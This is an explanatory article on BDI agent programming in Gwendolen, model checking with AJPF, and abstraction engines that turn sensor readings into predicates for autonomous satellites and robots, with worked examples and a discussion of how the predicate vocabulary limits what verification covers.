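# Abstraction engines between sensors and formally verified agents

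## BDI agents and how their programs are model-checked

An abstraction engine is a software component in some robots, vehicles and satellites. It turns sensor readings into predicates, which are simple true-or-false statements such as "there is an obstacle". A decision-making program, typically a BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent, then acts on them. Engineers want this program to be small and symbolic so that a computer can examine everything it might do. A camera image has too many possible values to examine this way, but a handful of predicates has only a few combinations.

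### Beliefs, goals, plans and intentions

The BDI model started in philosophy. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, trace it to Michael Bratman's book *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason*, which is about how people decide what to do. Programmers took up the idea in the 1980s and have since written BDI agents designed to control satellites, Mars rovers and robot arms for nuclear waste.

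In a BDI agent, a belief is a predicate that the agent currently holds true, stored in practice as an entry in a database. A robot believes `rubble(5,5)` if that entry is in its belief base, whether or not there is rubble in square (5,5). Desires are the agent's long-term goals, and most programmers just call them goals. Intentions are the goals the agent is actively pursuing, along with the steps it has adopted for reaching them. The programmer supplies these steps in advance as a library of plans, each suited to a particular kind of situation.

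Gwendolen, a BDI language that Louise Dennis and Berndt Farwer introduced in 2008, gives every plan the same form:

`trigger : {guard} ← body`

The trigger is an event, usually the arrival of a new belief or a new goal. The guard is a condition on what the agent believes (or has as a goal) at that moment. The body lists what to do: actions, changes to beliefs, new goals. Dennis (2024), in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*, teaches the language with a robot that clears rubble from a grid, and one of its plans is this:

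`+rubble(X, Y) : {B at(X, Y)} ← lift_rubble;`

This means "When you come to believe there is rubble in a square, and you believe you are in that square, lift the rubble." The plus sign marks something new, `B` means "believes", and the capital letters stand for whatever coordinates fit.

Suppose the robot has the goal of holding some rubble and believes that there may be rubble in squares (1,1), (3,3) and (5,5), when only (5,5) has any. One plan sends it to any candidate square that it has not yet ruled out. Another adds the belief "no rubble here" whenever the robot is in a square and has no belief that rubble is there. The robot therefore drives to (1,1) and then (3,3), rules out each in turn, and drives to (5,5), where the lifting plan applies. This is an "achieve" goal in Gwendolen, so the agent keeps looking for plans until it believes the goal has come true. With a "perform" goal, it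 would run a plan once and drop the goal without checking the result.

The guard for ruling out a square requires only that the belief `rubble` be absent, so a robot with a dead camera would meet that condition in every square.

The Gwendolen interpreter, the program that runs the agent, works in a loop. It picks an intention, finds the plans whose trigger and guard match, and applies one of them, by default the first in the programmer's list. It then carries out a single step and gets the latest percepts (whatever the agent can currently detect) from the environment. It adds a belief for each new percept and removes that belief when the percept disappears.

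The loop takes one step at a time from each intention in turn, so plans that look fine separately can interfere with each other. In the manual's example, a robot that finds rubble should switch on its warning lights, lift the rubble and switch the lights off. If an alarm sounds, it should go to square (0,0). In one run, the alarm sounds just as the robot finds rubble in (0,2). The robot switches on its lights, drives to (0,0) and only then performs the lift, two squares away from the rubble. To prevent this, the plan can use one command to lock the intention, so that the agent carries out steps from that intention only, and another to unlock it. But nobody would spot the need for these commands by reading the plans one by one, and a test would reveal it only if the alarm went off at the wrong moment.

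### Checking every run of a program

Model checking is a way to find such moments without relying on luck. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) compares it with testing and theorem proving. Testing is fast but covers only the runs somebody thought to try. Theorem proving can cover every run, but it usually takes an expert and a lot of labour. Model checking also covers every run, and does so automatically, but it needs a lot of computing time and memory.

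In model checking, the engineer writes down a property that should always hold, and the model checker searches the program's possible executions for one that violates it. If it finds one, it reports that execution as a counterexample, which the programmer can replay. If it checks every possible execution without finding a violation, the property holds. The search can only finish if the number of distinct states is finite and, in practice, not too large, so the method suits a program that reasons with a few predicates much better than one that works on raw sensor values.

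Model checking traditionally examines a model, which is a simplified description of the system in the model checker's own input language. The model may be correct while the software has a bug that the model leaves out. Program model checking avoids this problem by exploring the code that will actually run. For Java programs, the standard tool is Java PathFinder, which NASA developed. It runs the program on a special virtual machine that records every point where the execution could have gone differently. After following one branch to its end, it backs up and follows the next. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, warn that program model checking is typically much slower than checking a model.

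Model checking is only worth doing if a program has more than one possible run. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 has exactly one, so a single test is enough. BDI languages generally have no built-in randomness. According to Dennis's manual, executions branch either because several agents can act in different orders or because different information can reach an agent from outside. A single agent's runs therefore differ because of the percepts and messages it receives. During model checking, a stand-in for the world, also written in Java, supplies these at random.

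### MCAPL, AIL and AJPF

The MCAPL (Model Checking Agent Programming Languages) framework is software that brings agents and model checking together. It has two main parts. The Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) is a toolkit of Java components for building interpreters. It provides belief bases, plan libraries, intentions and reasoning loops that a language designer can adapt. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends Java PathFinder to check statements about beliefs, goals and intentions.

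A Gwendolen program runs inside an interpreter built from the AIL. The interpreter is a Java program, so AJPF can execute it on Java PathFinder's virtual machine and backtrack at every branching point. Each time the agent reaches a state that matters for the property, the interpreter notifies the model checker, which looks up the agent's current beliefs and intentions.

The layering was meant to avoid a separate encoding for each language. Before MCAPL, the same researchers had checked programs in AgentSpeak, another BDI language, by encoding the agent's states in the input language of an existing model checker. Every further language would have needed its own encoding by hand, which Dennis and colleagues called "tedious and error-prone". Once a language designer has written an interpreter using the AIL, MCAPL can model-check programs in that language. MCAPL now includes Gwendolen, a variant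 of Gwendolen for systems that mix symbolic decisions with continuous control, and a version of GOAL.

AJPF's weak point is its speed, as noted in the 2011 paper. In one of the manual's beginner exercises, which has two very simple agents, a robot that lifts rubble and a medic, AJPF checks that the medic never acquires a certain belief. The check took 14 seconds and went through 2,055 states. That is acceptable for an exercise, but the number of states grows quickly as agents and percepts are added.

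### Writing down what should hold

AJPF checks properties in a language of its own, the property specification language. Its basic statements describe one moment in a run:

| Statement | True when |
|---|---|
| B(agent, f) | f follows from the agent's beliefs |
| G(agent, f) | f is one of the agent's goals |
| A(agent, f) | the last action to change the environment was f, and this agent took it |
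| I(agent, f) | f is one of the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| P(f) | f is a percept that holds in the environment |

Engineers combine these with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and with two symbols for time. The box □ ("always") means that what follows it holds at every moment of the run from now on, and the diamond ◇ ("eventually") means that it holds at some moment from now on. A property counts as proved only if it holds in every run.

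Dennis and colleagues give an example from a robot that searches a disaster area for a buried person:

□( B(searcher, can_leave) → ( B(searcher, found) ∨ B(searcher, area_empty) ) )

The arrow stands for "if … then" and ∨ for "or". The formula means that, at every moment, if the searcher believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. AJPF proved this for a stand-in world in which the robot might or might not detect a human each time it requested percepts.

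Another of their formulas looks ahead in time:

B(robot, found_human) → ◇( B(robot, is_free) ∨ I(robot, make_free) )

An engineer can check that if the robot believes it has found a trapped human, then eventually it either believes the human is free or intends to free them. A formula about actions alone would miss the intention. A robot may be behaving correctly even if it cannot free the human yet because a slab is in the way. The intention operator lets the engineer require that the robot has at least adopted a plan to do so. The aim, according to the 2011 paper, is to verify why an agent chose a course of action as well as what it did.

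Both formulas refer only to the agent's internal state, not to whether there really is a human under the rubble.

### A robot, an obstacle and a path

Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a conference paper from 2022, has an example small enough to check by hand. A robot's decision-maker receives just two predicates, `obstacle` and `path`, and has two plans: if you believe there is an obstacle, stop; if you believe there is a path, follow it. A separate control system carries out whichever command the agent sends. The property to check is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. In the notation above, one could write it as

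□( B(robot, obstacle) → ◇A(robot, stop) )

Dennis gives the plans in English. In Gwendolen they might look like this, as two ways of handling a single goal to travel:

`+!travel [perform] : {B obstacle} ← stop;`

`+!travel [perform] : {B path} ← follow_path;`

The exclamation mark shows that the trigger is a goal. Since the interpreter takes the first plan that fits, the order of these two lines decides their priority. Two predicates that can each be true or false make four cases:

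| What the robot believes | Stop plan comes first | Path plan comes first |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle, no path | No plan applies | No plan applies |
| Obstacle, no path | Stops | Stops |
| Path, no obstacle | Follows the path | Follows the path |
| Obstacle and path | Stops | **Follows the path** |

In the top row and in the row with only a path, the property holds trivially because the robot does not believe there is an obstacle. In the row with only an obstacle, the stop plan is the only one that applies, so its place in the list makes no difference. The order matters only in the last row, where both guards are true. If the path plan comes first, the robot carries on along the path with an obstacle in front of it.

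A tester who tried the robot with a box on open ground, and then on a clear path, would see correct behaviour both times with either version of the program. The mistake appears only when the box is on the path. A model checker goes through all four cases and returns the bad one as a counterexample. The programmer can then swap the two lines, or add "and you do not believe there is an obstacle" to the guard of the path plan so that the order no longer matters. Dennis reports that errors of this kind, in which the program handles each event correctly but not several at once, are typical of those the method finds.

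The property is worded as "try to stop" because the check covers only the agent's choice of command. Whether the wheels then stop turning depends on the control system and the brakes.

### Current use

Researchers still recommend this approach, at least for autonomous systems whose wrong decisions could hurt somebody. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose it for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores, with a BDI agent making the high-level decisions and machine learning restricted to narrower jobs such as classifying images. They name Gwendolen and AJPF as suitable tools, partly because AJPF checks the program that the robot will run, and does so before operation, so the check doesn't slow the robot down. The paper gives a design and a worked example, and leaves the implementation to future work.

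*Safe-ROS* (2025), an architecture for robots in safety-critical settings, is better evidence that people still use the tools. It uses a BDI agent as the robot's safety function and AJPF to check that the agent meets formal safety requirements. The software's upkeep is less encouraging. The 2024 release of MCAPL runs only on Java 8, which dates from 2014, because its bundled copy of Java PathFinder does not work with later versions.

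*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a research roadmap, also includes BDI agents in its plans. For the near term, it recommends combining BDI reasoning with the control loops that let a system adapt as conditions change. Its longer-term goal is systems in which mathematical proofs cover both the high-level reasoning and the learned components. AJPF already supplies proofs about the high-level reasoning, of the kind in the obstacle example.

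## What an abstraction engine does

In the obstacle example, the robot's decision-maker received the predicates `obstacle` and `path` ready-made. On a real robot, the abstraction engine has to derive them from sensor readings. It also translates the agent's decisions into commands that the hardware can carry out. *Declarative Abstractions for Agent Based Hybrid Control Systems*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, described the design in 2010, during a project on autonomous satellites.

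### Numbers that arrive too fast

Sensors mostly produce continuous data, while BDI languages work with predicates. *Satellite Control Using Rational Agent Programming* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a thruster, a small engine that moves a satellite. The control system works with facts such as "thruster fuel pressure is 65.3", but the decision-maker needs something like "a thruster is broken", because nobody wants to write separate plans for pressures of 65.2 and 65.3.

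Gwendolen allows arithmetic in the guard of a plan, so in principle the agent could compare the pressure with a limit itself. But Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2010) explain in *Agent Based Approaches to Engineering Autonomous Space Software* that reasoning is slow compared with the flow of incoming data, and that a program that tries to reason and handle the data at once can get "clogged". The Gwendolen interpreter carries out one step at a time, and every new belief may trigger a plan. In their system, the satellite's location alone takes six numbers. A satellite is always drifting a little, so practically every reading would arrive as a new belief, and hardly any would call for a decision.

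The design therefore splits the agent in two. The abstraction engine processes every sensor reading and passes information on only when a change might matter to a decision. The reasoning engine, which is the BDI agent proper, handles those few changes.

### The alternative: hybrid automata

Engineers already had a way to combine continuous control with decisions. A satellite normally holds its position with a feedback controller, which compares sensor readings with a desired state and adjusts the thrust to reduce the difference. This works well for small errors. If a fuel line bursts, however, gradually adjusting the thrust is not enough, and the satellite needs to switch to another line or another controller.

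A hybrid automaton combines both kinds of behaviour in one model. In each of its states, equations called flow conditions describe how quantities such as position and pressure change over time. Each state also has an invariant condition. When that condition fails, the system must move to another state, where jump conditions set the starting values. A bouncing ball, for example, moves smoothly through the air and abruptly reverses direction when it hits the floor.

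For a satellite, one state might be "x thruster on fuel line 1", with the invariant that the fuel pressure stays above some limit. When the pressure drops below that limit, the automaton jumps to "x thruster on fuel line 2". The satellite has thrusters in three directions, each with two fuel lines, so a single automaton for all of them needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, or 16 if it also has to track whether the satellite is in position.

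Dennis and colleagues give several reasons for keeping decisions out of such a model. Code that mixes decisions with control is harder to understand, either part is harder to reuse elsewhere, and it is harder to extract an explanation of why the system did something. *Autonomous Systems Architectures*, a chapter in a 2023 book by Dennis and Michael Fisher, repeats this last objection and treats it as the main problem with mixed designs.

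The other reasons concern verification. To check a hybrid automaton, a model checker calculates the range of values each quantity could reach in each state. That range depends on the values when the automaton enters the state, which depend on the previous state, and so on. So an engineer generally can't check only the states that involve decisions, and a change in one place may mean redoing the whole analysis.

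The tools also tend to restrict the conditions, and many accept only linear inequalities joined by "and". A decision with more complicated logic then has to be split into a series of small transitions, which adds still more states. Finally, a hybrid automaton describes the physics along with the software, so it can't be installed on a satellite as a program. Checking it means checking a model instead of the program that will run, which program model checking was meant to avoid.

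Putting the decisions in a separate agent program makes it difficult to apply the well-developed methods for proving things about hybrid automata, such as that two cars will never collide. Dennis and colleagues see their approach as complementary to work on hybrid automata, which often reduces the decisions to an arbitrary choice between options and concentrates on the control. They check the decisions and rely on a separate analysis of the control system.

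In *Reducing Code Complexity in Hybrid Autonomous Control Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues also tried to measure the difference in complexity. They programmed a satellite to cope with thruster failures, once with a BDI agent and once with a finite state machine (a network of discrete states and transitions) built in a standard MATLAB package. As they added spare thrusters, the agent version grew by seven lines of code per thruster, while the state machine grew exponentially. All seven lines went into the abstraction engine, so the reasoning engine's code stayed the same.

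This is decent evidence about how the two designs scale, but not about how many bugs they contain, because the researchers assumed that shorter code means fewer errors and did not count errors. They compared lines of code with states and table entries, so only the growth rates are comparable. The same team also wrote both versions.

In their 2010 satellite article, Dennis and colleagues reject neural networks for decision-making because the networks make it hard to tell why a system acts as it does, which is a serious drawback when engineers have to debug an expensive spacecraft. They add, however, that such methods can help turn sensor data into logical statements.

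### Four engines and four sets

The 2010 design divides the satellite's software into four engines, which communicate through four sets of data:

| Symbol | Name | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Π | Physical engine | The feedback controllers, with their sensors and hardware |
| Ω | Continuous engine | A calculator for numerical problems, such as finding a path back to orbit |
| A | Abstraction engine | The translator between numbers and predicates |
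| R | Reasoning engine | The BDI agent that makes the decisions |
| Δ | Incoming data | Readings from the physical engine that A has not yet collected |
| Σ | Shared beliefs | Predicates that both A and R can read and change |
| Γ | Actions | Things R wants the physical engine to do |
| Q | Queries | Calculations R wants from the continuous engine |

The state of the whole system is the list ⟨Π, Ω, A, R, Δ, Σ, Γ, Q⟩. Dennis and colleagues define the design by an operational semantics, a set of rules for how this list may change at each step. The rules leave the inner workings of each engine mostly unspecified, so an abstraction engine can be any program that reads and writes the sets in the permitted ways.

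Data from the physical engine consist of a text tag followed by some numbers. A function called *fof* turns them into a predicate. For example, it turns the tag `xthruster1` and three numbers into `thruster(x, 1, C, V, P)`, where C is the current, V the voltage and P the fuel pressure. These predicates still contain real numbers. In a second stage, called *abs* in the semantics, the abstraction engine turns them into simple predicates such as `broken(x)` and adds those to Σ.

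The rule for collecting data looks like this, with dots for the parts that stay the same:

⟨…, (L, Aᵣ), R, Δ, …⟩ → ⟨…, (fof(Δ) : L, A′ᵣ), R, ∅, …⟩

L is a log of past readings and Aᵣ is the rest of the abstraction engine. In one step, the engine reads everything in Δ, puts the translated data at the front of its log and updates its internal state from Aᵣ to A′ᵣ. Δ is then empty (∅), ready for the next batch.

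Either engine can add a belief b to the set of shared beliefs Σ, which changes it to Σ ∪ {b}, or remove b, which leaves Σ \ {b}. Reading Σ does not empty it. The reasoning engine has no rule for reading Δ, so it receives a raw measurement only if the abstraction engine shares one.

Reification is the reverse translation. To request an action, the reasoning engine puts an abstract action γ into Γ. The abstraction engine works out the concrete commands, sends them to the physical engine and deletes γ from Γ. The rules treat this as a single step, however many commands it takes. Queries work similarly. The reasoning engine puts a pair (q, V) into Q, where q is the question and V stands for the unknown answer. The abstraction engine adds any numbers the calculation needs and passes the query to the continuous engine. When the continuous engine returns the answer t, t replaces V and the reasoning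 engine collects it.

In the prototype, the physical and continuous engines ran in MATLAB, with a simulated satellite. The abstraction and reasoning engines were separate Gwendolen agents. A thin Java layer connected them, held the four sets and carried out *fof*.

### One reading from a thruster

The researchers tested the design on a satellite in geostationary orbit. Such a satellite circles above the equator once per rotation of the Earth, so it appears stationary from the ground. Sunlight and the gravity of the Moon and Sun make it drift slowly out of position, which a feedback controller can correct. Fuel venting from a burst line can push it much further.

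The simulated satellite had thrusters in three directions, x, y and z, with two fuel lines for each thruster and up to five spare thrusters. The shared belief `thruster_bank_line(X, N, L)` records that, in direction X, the satellite is currently using thruster N and fuel line L. The abstraction engine detects a broken thruster with this plan:

`+thruster(X, N, C, V, P) : {~B broken(X), B thruster_bank_line(X, N, L), P < 1} ← +Σ broken(X);`

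In words: when a new reading arrives for the thruster in use, and you don't already believe it is broken, and the fuel pressure is below 1, share the belief that it is broken. (The published listing has `P1 < 1`, which looks like a misprint, since nothing in the plan gives `P1` a value. The researchers' later satellite code has `P < 1`.)

Suppose the satellite is using thruster 1 and fuel line 1 in the x direction, and the line bursts. The next reading shows a current of 0.8, a voltage of 12.1 and a pressure of 0.4. These numbers are made up, but the steps follow the published code:

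| Step | What happens | Effect on the sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The physical engine sends its reading | Δ contains `xthruster1` with 0.8, 12.1 and 0.4 |
| 2 | The abstraction engine collects it as `thruster(x, 1, 0.8, 12.1, 0.4)` | Δ becomes empty |
| 3 | The pressure is below 1, so the plan above applies | Σ gains `broken(x)` |
| 4 | The reasoning engine reads the shared beliefs | No change |
| 5 | The reasoning engine decides to change fuel line | Γ gains `change_fuel_line(x, 1)` |
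| 6 | The abstraction engine switches the valves | Γ loses the request; Σ now records line 2 and loses `broken(x)` |

In step 5, the reasoning engine uses a plan that is much simpler than anything a control engineer would need to write:

`+broken(X) : {B thruster_bank_line(X, N, 1)} ← perform(change_fuel_line(X, N));`

If a thruster breaks while it is on line 1, the agent's plan is to ask for a change of line, and if it breaks on line 2, the agent asks for a spare thruster instead. The variable X in these two plans can stand for any direction, so they cover every thruster on the satellite.

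In step 6, the abstraction engine translates the request into the command `set_valves(x, 1, off, off, on, on)`, which turns two valves off and two on. Switching to a spare thruster takes three commands: select the new thruster, turn off the old one and turn on the new one. The reasoning engine doesn't need any of these details.

Much of the information is lost between steps 2 and 3. Pressures of 0.4 and 0.99 both produce `broken(x)`, and the current and voltage have no effect. Another plan removes `broken(x)` when the pressure is above 1. At exactly 1, neither plan applies, so the agent keeps its previous belief.

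The abstraction engine also removes `broken(x)` in step 6, right after switching the valves and before it has any evidence that the new line works. To catch a mistaken removal, another plan checks the stored pressure reading whenever `broken(x)` is removed, and restores the belief if the pressure is below 1. But that reading may still be from the burst line, in which case the reasoning engine could conclude that line 2 had failed too and give up a thruster that was now working.

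In the later code for satellites in low Earth orbit, whose reasoning engine the team also model-checked, the abstraction engine deletes the old reading, waits for the valves to take effect and only then withdraws `broken(x)`. If the pressure is still low, the next reading restores the belief.

### Getting back into position

For example, each time six new location numbers arrive for the satellite, the abstraction engine queries the continuous engine to check whether the satellite is still within an acceptable distance of its place in orbit. The continuous engine returns `in` or `out`, and the abstraction engine changes the shared beliefs only if this answer differs from what they already record. While the satellite stays where it should be, new location readings therefore give the reasoning engine nothing to process.

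When the shared belief changes to `proximity_to_centre(out)`, the reasoning engine adopts the goal of getting back and queries for a plan. Its query contains no coordinates. The abstraction engine adds the current location, and the continuous engine calculates a path back and a controller to follow it. The reasoning engine receives only a name for the result, which in the satellite program arrives as another shared belief. The reasoning engine then requests execution of the named plan, and the abstraction engine passes the instruction to the physical engine.

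Some details of the new controller bypass the abstraction engine. The continuous engine saves them in a file that the physical engine can open, so the agent can choose a path through space without representing what the path looks like.

Dennis and colleagues tested this in simulation with faults ranging from short circuits to burst fuel lines. They report that the satellite returned to its position and held it while dealing with thruster failures. They give no figures, so the tests show that the design can work but not how reliably.

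### Bookkeeping in the code

Dennis and colleagues were not satisfied with their own abstraction engine. They had hoped that a reader could see directly from the code which readings produce which predicates, and which commands carry out which actions. This is more or less true for `broken(x)`, because one plan contains both the reading and the conclusion, but not for the satellite's position. The plan that receives the location requests a calculation, suspends itself until the result arrives, deletes the result so that it will suspend properly for the next calculation, and stores the answer as a private belief. That belief triggers another plan, which updates the shared beliefs. The researchers call this "call-suspend-clean-up" sequence awkward and say that housekeeping obscures the translation.

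The same thing happens in the other direction. The plan for switching to a spare thruster has seven steps. Three are commands to the hardware, and the other four work out the number of the next thruster and keep the shared beliefs up to date.

Mistakes in code like this are easy to miss. In the published listings, the reasoning engine requests `change_bank(X, N)`, with two arguments, but the abstraction engine only has a plan for `change_bank(T)`, with one. If someone ran the program as printed, the request for a spare thruster would match no plan. The version that ran in the simulation presumably didn't have this problem, but studying the reasoning engine alone would not reveal this kind of error.

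Dennis and colleagues suspected that a BDI language was the wrong choice for the abstraction engine, because BDI languages are for making decisions and abstraction doesn't involve any. They considered stream processing, a technique for running continuous queries on data as they arrive. This would also have helped with abstractions that depend on the past. The 2010 rules give the abstraction engine a log of earlier readings, but the prototype kept only the latest reading.

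The team wrote the MATLAB functions in sEnglish, a restricted form of English that compiles into program code, so that an engineer could read what a calculation was supposed to mean. This did not make the Gwendolen plans around the calculations any easier to understand.

### A robot arm, a convoy and LEGO rovers

The first version of the software could only connect to MATLAB. *ROS-AIL Integration* (Dennis, 2014) describes a more general version for other platforms, including LEGO robots and the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used system that lets the parts of a robot exchange messages. For each application, a programmer writes a Java class that receives ROS messages and converts them into predicates.

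Researchers then built several systems for uses unrelated to space. *Agent-based Autonomous Systems and Abstraction Engines* (Dennis, Aitken and colleagues, 2016) examines how well the original design suited three of them.

One example was a robot arm that sorts objects, for use in recycling or in handling nuclear waste. A computer vision system identifies the items on a tray and publishes their types and locations. The abstraction engine removes the locations and passes the types to the reasoning engine, which assigns plant matter to compost, paper to recycling and bricks to landfill. The abstraction engine then adds the locations back so that the arm can reach each item.

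A later version of the arm lifts a canister into a set of grooves and opens it with a cutting tool before sorting the contents. To avoid destroying the test pieces, the researchers marked the cut with a laser pen instead of making it. When they simulated a pen failure, the agent had the arm use another pen.

Another system was a simulated convoy of road vehicles, in which a person drives the first vehicle and the others follow automatically. While the lead vehicle sends wireless messages about its braking and acceleration, the followers can drive close together and save fuel. If the messages stop, the followers have to rely on their distance sensors and leave larger gaps. Two low-level controllers keep these distances. Each vehicle has its own pair of engines. The reasoning engine chooses between the controllers and manages the messages for joining or leaving the convoy. The abstraction engine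 mainly monitors the distance sensors and checks that communication still works.

The third was an activity for schoolchildren, with a LEGO robot standing in for a planetary rover. The children see how simple thresholds turn sensor readings into beliefs such as `obstacle` and `path`. They can then make up rules for how the robot should react when an obstacle appears or goes away.

None of the three systems had a continuous engine, and it did not always make sense to speak of a single physical engine. The robot arm, for example, had a vision system and an arm controller that also communicated directly with each other. The LEGO rovers sometimes reacted to a rule later than the Bluetooth connection could fully explain. After investigating, the researchers concluded that a BDI agent was too heavy a tool for abstraction. For every sensor reading, the abstraction engine used logical inference to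 match events to plans, when it only needed to compare a number with a threshold.

Splitting the agent in two was meant to solve the speed problem, but it protected only the reasoning engine from the large volume of data. The abstraction engine was still a Gwendolen agent and had to process all of that data, so the problem recurred there.

### The 2016 revision

The revised design has six parts, ⟨Δ, Π, A, R, Σ, Γ⟩, where the original had eight. It drops the continuous engine Ω and the set of queries Q. Δ is now a set of input channels and Π a set of output channels, and a system can have as many of each as it needs. When the agent needs a calculation, the abstraction engine sends a request on an output channel and later receives the answer on an input channel. One of the two engines must match each answer to its request. The abstraction engine no longer has to receive its data in logical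 form. The shared beliefs work as before.

Dennis and colleagues illustrate the new rules with the LEGO rover. It has two input channels, one for distance and one for colour:

Δ = {{50}, {⟨1, 5, 6⟩}}

An object is 50 centimetres away, and the colour sensor is pointing at something almost black. When the abstraction engine reads the distance channel, it removes the value 50 and gains the belief `distance(50)`. The colour reading stays in its channel until the engine reads that too.

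In the other direction, suppose the reasoning engine puts `turn_right` into Γ. The abstraction engine reads it, which removes it from Γ, and translates it into two commands, one to run the right wheel backwards and one to run the left wheel forwards. It publishes them one after the other on the channel to the robot. Under the 2010 rules, the translation and its effect on the hardware were a single step. The new rules allow a state in which the request is gone from Γ and only one wheel has received its command, which is closer to how a real robot behaves.

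The new rules required few changes to the software, partly because programmers had already made many of the necessary changes along the way. For the second version of the LEGO activity, the team replaced the agent-based abstraction engine with an ordinary Java class. According to the paper, this removed the lag the old engine had caused, and feedback from teachers and demonstrators suggested that children enjoyed the second version more. The paper gives no timings, and the second version also ran on newer LEGO robots and used tablets instead of laptops. The paper's explanation for the lag is still plausible, since comparing two numbers takes a Java program almost no time.

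Programmers can still write an abstraction engine as an agent in EASS, MCAPL's variant of Gwendolen for mixed systems. EASS is named after the Engineering Autonomous Space Software project that produced it, and Dennis devotes a chapter of the 2024 manual to it.

### Thresholds, and what they cannot detect

In 2016, the abstraction engines still worked almost entirely by thresholding. A pressure below 1 meant a thruster was broken, and a distance below some limit meant there was an obstacle. Thresholding is crude, but an engineer can read the threshold, argue about it and change it. The same reading, with the same beliefs already in place, also always leads to the same result.

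A threshold on the latest reading cannot express a condition that depends on earlier readings, such as "the pressure has been falling for a minute". The 2016 paper proposes connecting abstraction engines to existing stream-processing tools, which can recognise patterns of events in incoming data.

Other predicates could not be produced by a simple threshold, however much history the engine kept. No single number in a camera image shows whether an object is paper or brick. The robot arm could sort such objects only because the computer vision system had already identified them. That was the hard part of the translation, and the abstraction engine only had to remove the coordinates. If the vision system mistook a brick for paper, the abstraction engine would pass on the wrong label, and the reasoning engine would decide to recycle the brick, which would be the correct decision given that label.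 The researchers knew that this could happen, and the later version of the agent also reasons about how accurate and reliable the vision system's information is.

The team did something similar with an adaptive cruise control based on other researchers' work. Its agent relies on the predicate `safe`, which means that the car is a safe distance from the one in front. A separate program uses both cars' positions, speeds and braking limits to calculate whether `safe` is true, and the abstraction engine just forwards the result. Dennis and colleagues note that the abstraction engine could have done the calculation itself.

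In practice, the translation layer can extend well beyond the component called the abstraction engine. For the cruise control, it includes a formula that anyone can inspect, and for the robot arm, it includes an image classifier. The accuracy of the agent's beliefs about the tray depends mostly on that classifier.

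## How the predicates define what is verified

AJPF can only explore Java programs, so its search can't include a camera, a fuel valve or a satellite simulated in MATLAB. Before checking a reasoning engine, an engineer has to replace the abstraction engine and everything below it with a Java program, called the verification environment, that supplies predicates. The agent's own code doesn't change. The proof covers how the agent reacts to whatever this environment can supply, so the list of predicates largely determines what is verified.

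### Reading the list off the code

In their 2016 work on practical verification, Dennis and colleagues used the abstraction engine's code to list the predicates that the agent might receive. In their architecture, sensor information can reach the reasoning engine only through the shared beliefs, Σ, and the code marks every change to that set with `+Σ` or `-Σ`. An engineer can search the code for these symbols and write down the predicate that follows each one. This finite set of predicates is the system's vocabulary.

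The published code for a satellite in low Earth orbit contains nine such changes, which involve just four predicates. The plan that reports a broken thruster when the fuel pressure is below 1 adds only `broken(X)` to the list.

The code does not show which values X can take, but the verifiers knew from the hardware that the thrusters were x, y and z. Another predicate contains the name of a plan for moving the satellite. This was harder to handle because the continuous engine generates these names at run time. The reasoning engine passes the name on without examining it, so its behaviour is the same for any name, and the verifiers used a single placeholder, `plan`.

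The proof does not depend on anything else in the abstraction engine, including the pressure limit of 1. If an engineer changed the limit to 5, AJPF would run the same search and get the same result. But if the engineer added a new predicate, such as `low_fuel`, the old proof would not cover it, because AJPF never tested the agent with that belief.

Dennis and colleagues compiled their lists of inputs by hand. They suggest automating this step to avoid missing an input, since AJPF could then report success without having tested the agent on it.

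### How a random choice becomes a search

The verification environment supplies random subsets of the vocabulary. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes how the code numbers the possible subsets, picks a number at random and supplies the matching predicates. In the obstacle example, the numbers 1 to 4 would stand for the four combinations of `obstacle` and `path`.

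When run normally, this program picks one number and gives the robot one set of beliefs. Under AJPF, the random choice is a branching point, so the model checker tries all four numbers, regardless of how likely each subset is in reality. When the robot next acts, the environment discards the old predicates and picks again, so each branch splits into four more.

Some of these branches reach the same state. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), a paper about agents that work within organisations, mentions that Java PathFinder uses state matching to reduce the search. If an execution reaches a state that the model checker has already explored, the model checker doesn't need to explore it again. This also lets the search finish for an agent that is meant to run forever, as long as the agent has a finite number of states.

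### Counting the subsets

Each predicate can be present or absent, so n predicates have 2ⁿ subsets. Two predicates have 4, four have 16 and eight have 256.

Arguments increase the number quickly. With three thrusters, `broken(X)` counts as three predicates, `broken(x)`, `broken(y)` and `broken(z)`, which already have 8 subsets. If a predicate has two arguments, the numbers of permitted values multiply. This is the vocabulary of the low-Earth-orbit satellite:

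| Predicate | Meaning | Permitted arguments | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| `close_to(Pos)` | The satellite is close to this position | none, left, middle, right, topleft, topright, bottomleft, bottomright | 8 |
| `broken(X)` | This thruster is broken | x, y, z | 3 |
| `thruster_bank_line(X, B, L)` | This thruster is in bank B and using fuel line L | x, y, z; line 1 or 2 | 6 |
| `get_close_to(Pos, P)` | P is a plan for moving to this position | The 8 positions above; `plan` | 8 |

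The total is 25 with the bank number fixed, since these examples don't use it. A single choice therefore has 2²⁵, or 33,554,432, possible subsets. Two choices in a row give about 1.1 quadrillion sequences, although state matching would merge many of them.

Every extra predicate doubles the number of subsets, a growth known as state explosion. A fourth thruster would add three predicates, one for `broken` and two for fuel lines, and so multiply the number of subsets by 8. Dennis and colleagues note that the number of sensor values is a bigger problem than the number of sensors.

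### Unstructured and structured environments

An environment is unstructured if it can supply any combination of predicates in any order. Ferrando and colleagues represent it as a network with one state for every subset of the predicates, where each state can lead to any other. A structured environment is assumed to exclude some of these states or transitions. For instance, it might never supply `driver_brakes` and `driver_accelerates` together.

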